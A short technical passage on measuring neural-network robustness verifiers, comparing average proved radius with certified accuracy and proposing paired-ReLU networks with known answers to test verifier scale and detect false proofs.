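The largest radius that a verifier can prove for each image remains informative when certified accuracy at the usual radius is zero. Moving to a larger network might reduce the average proved radius from 2/255 to 0.1/255, a decline that certified accuracy at 8/255 would miss if it were zero for both networks. The area measure described earlier also helps distinguish a fragile network from a weak verifier, but both measures require several verification runs per image.

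Researchers can attribute every failure to the verifier only on instances with known answers, which can also expose false proofs. The published set stops at 128 pairs, but the paired-ReLU construction works for any number, so a researcher could build a robust network with millions of units and know the answer without an exact search. Such a test would show whether a verifier can handle the network's size and memory demands. The verifier's success rate would be a poor guide to its performance on trained networks, where the same verifiers have ranked differently.
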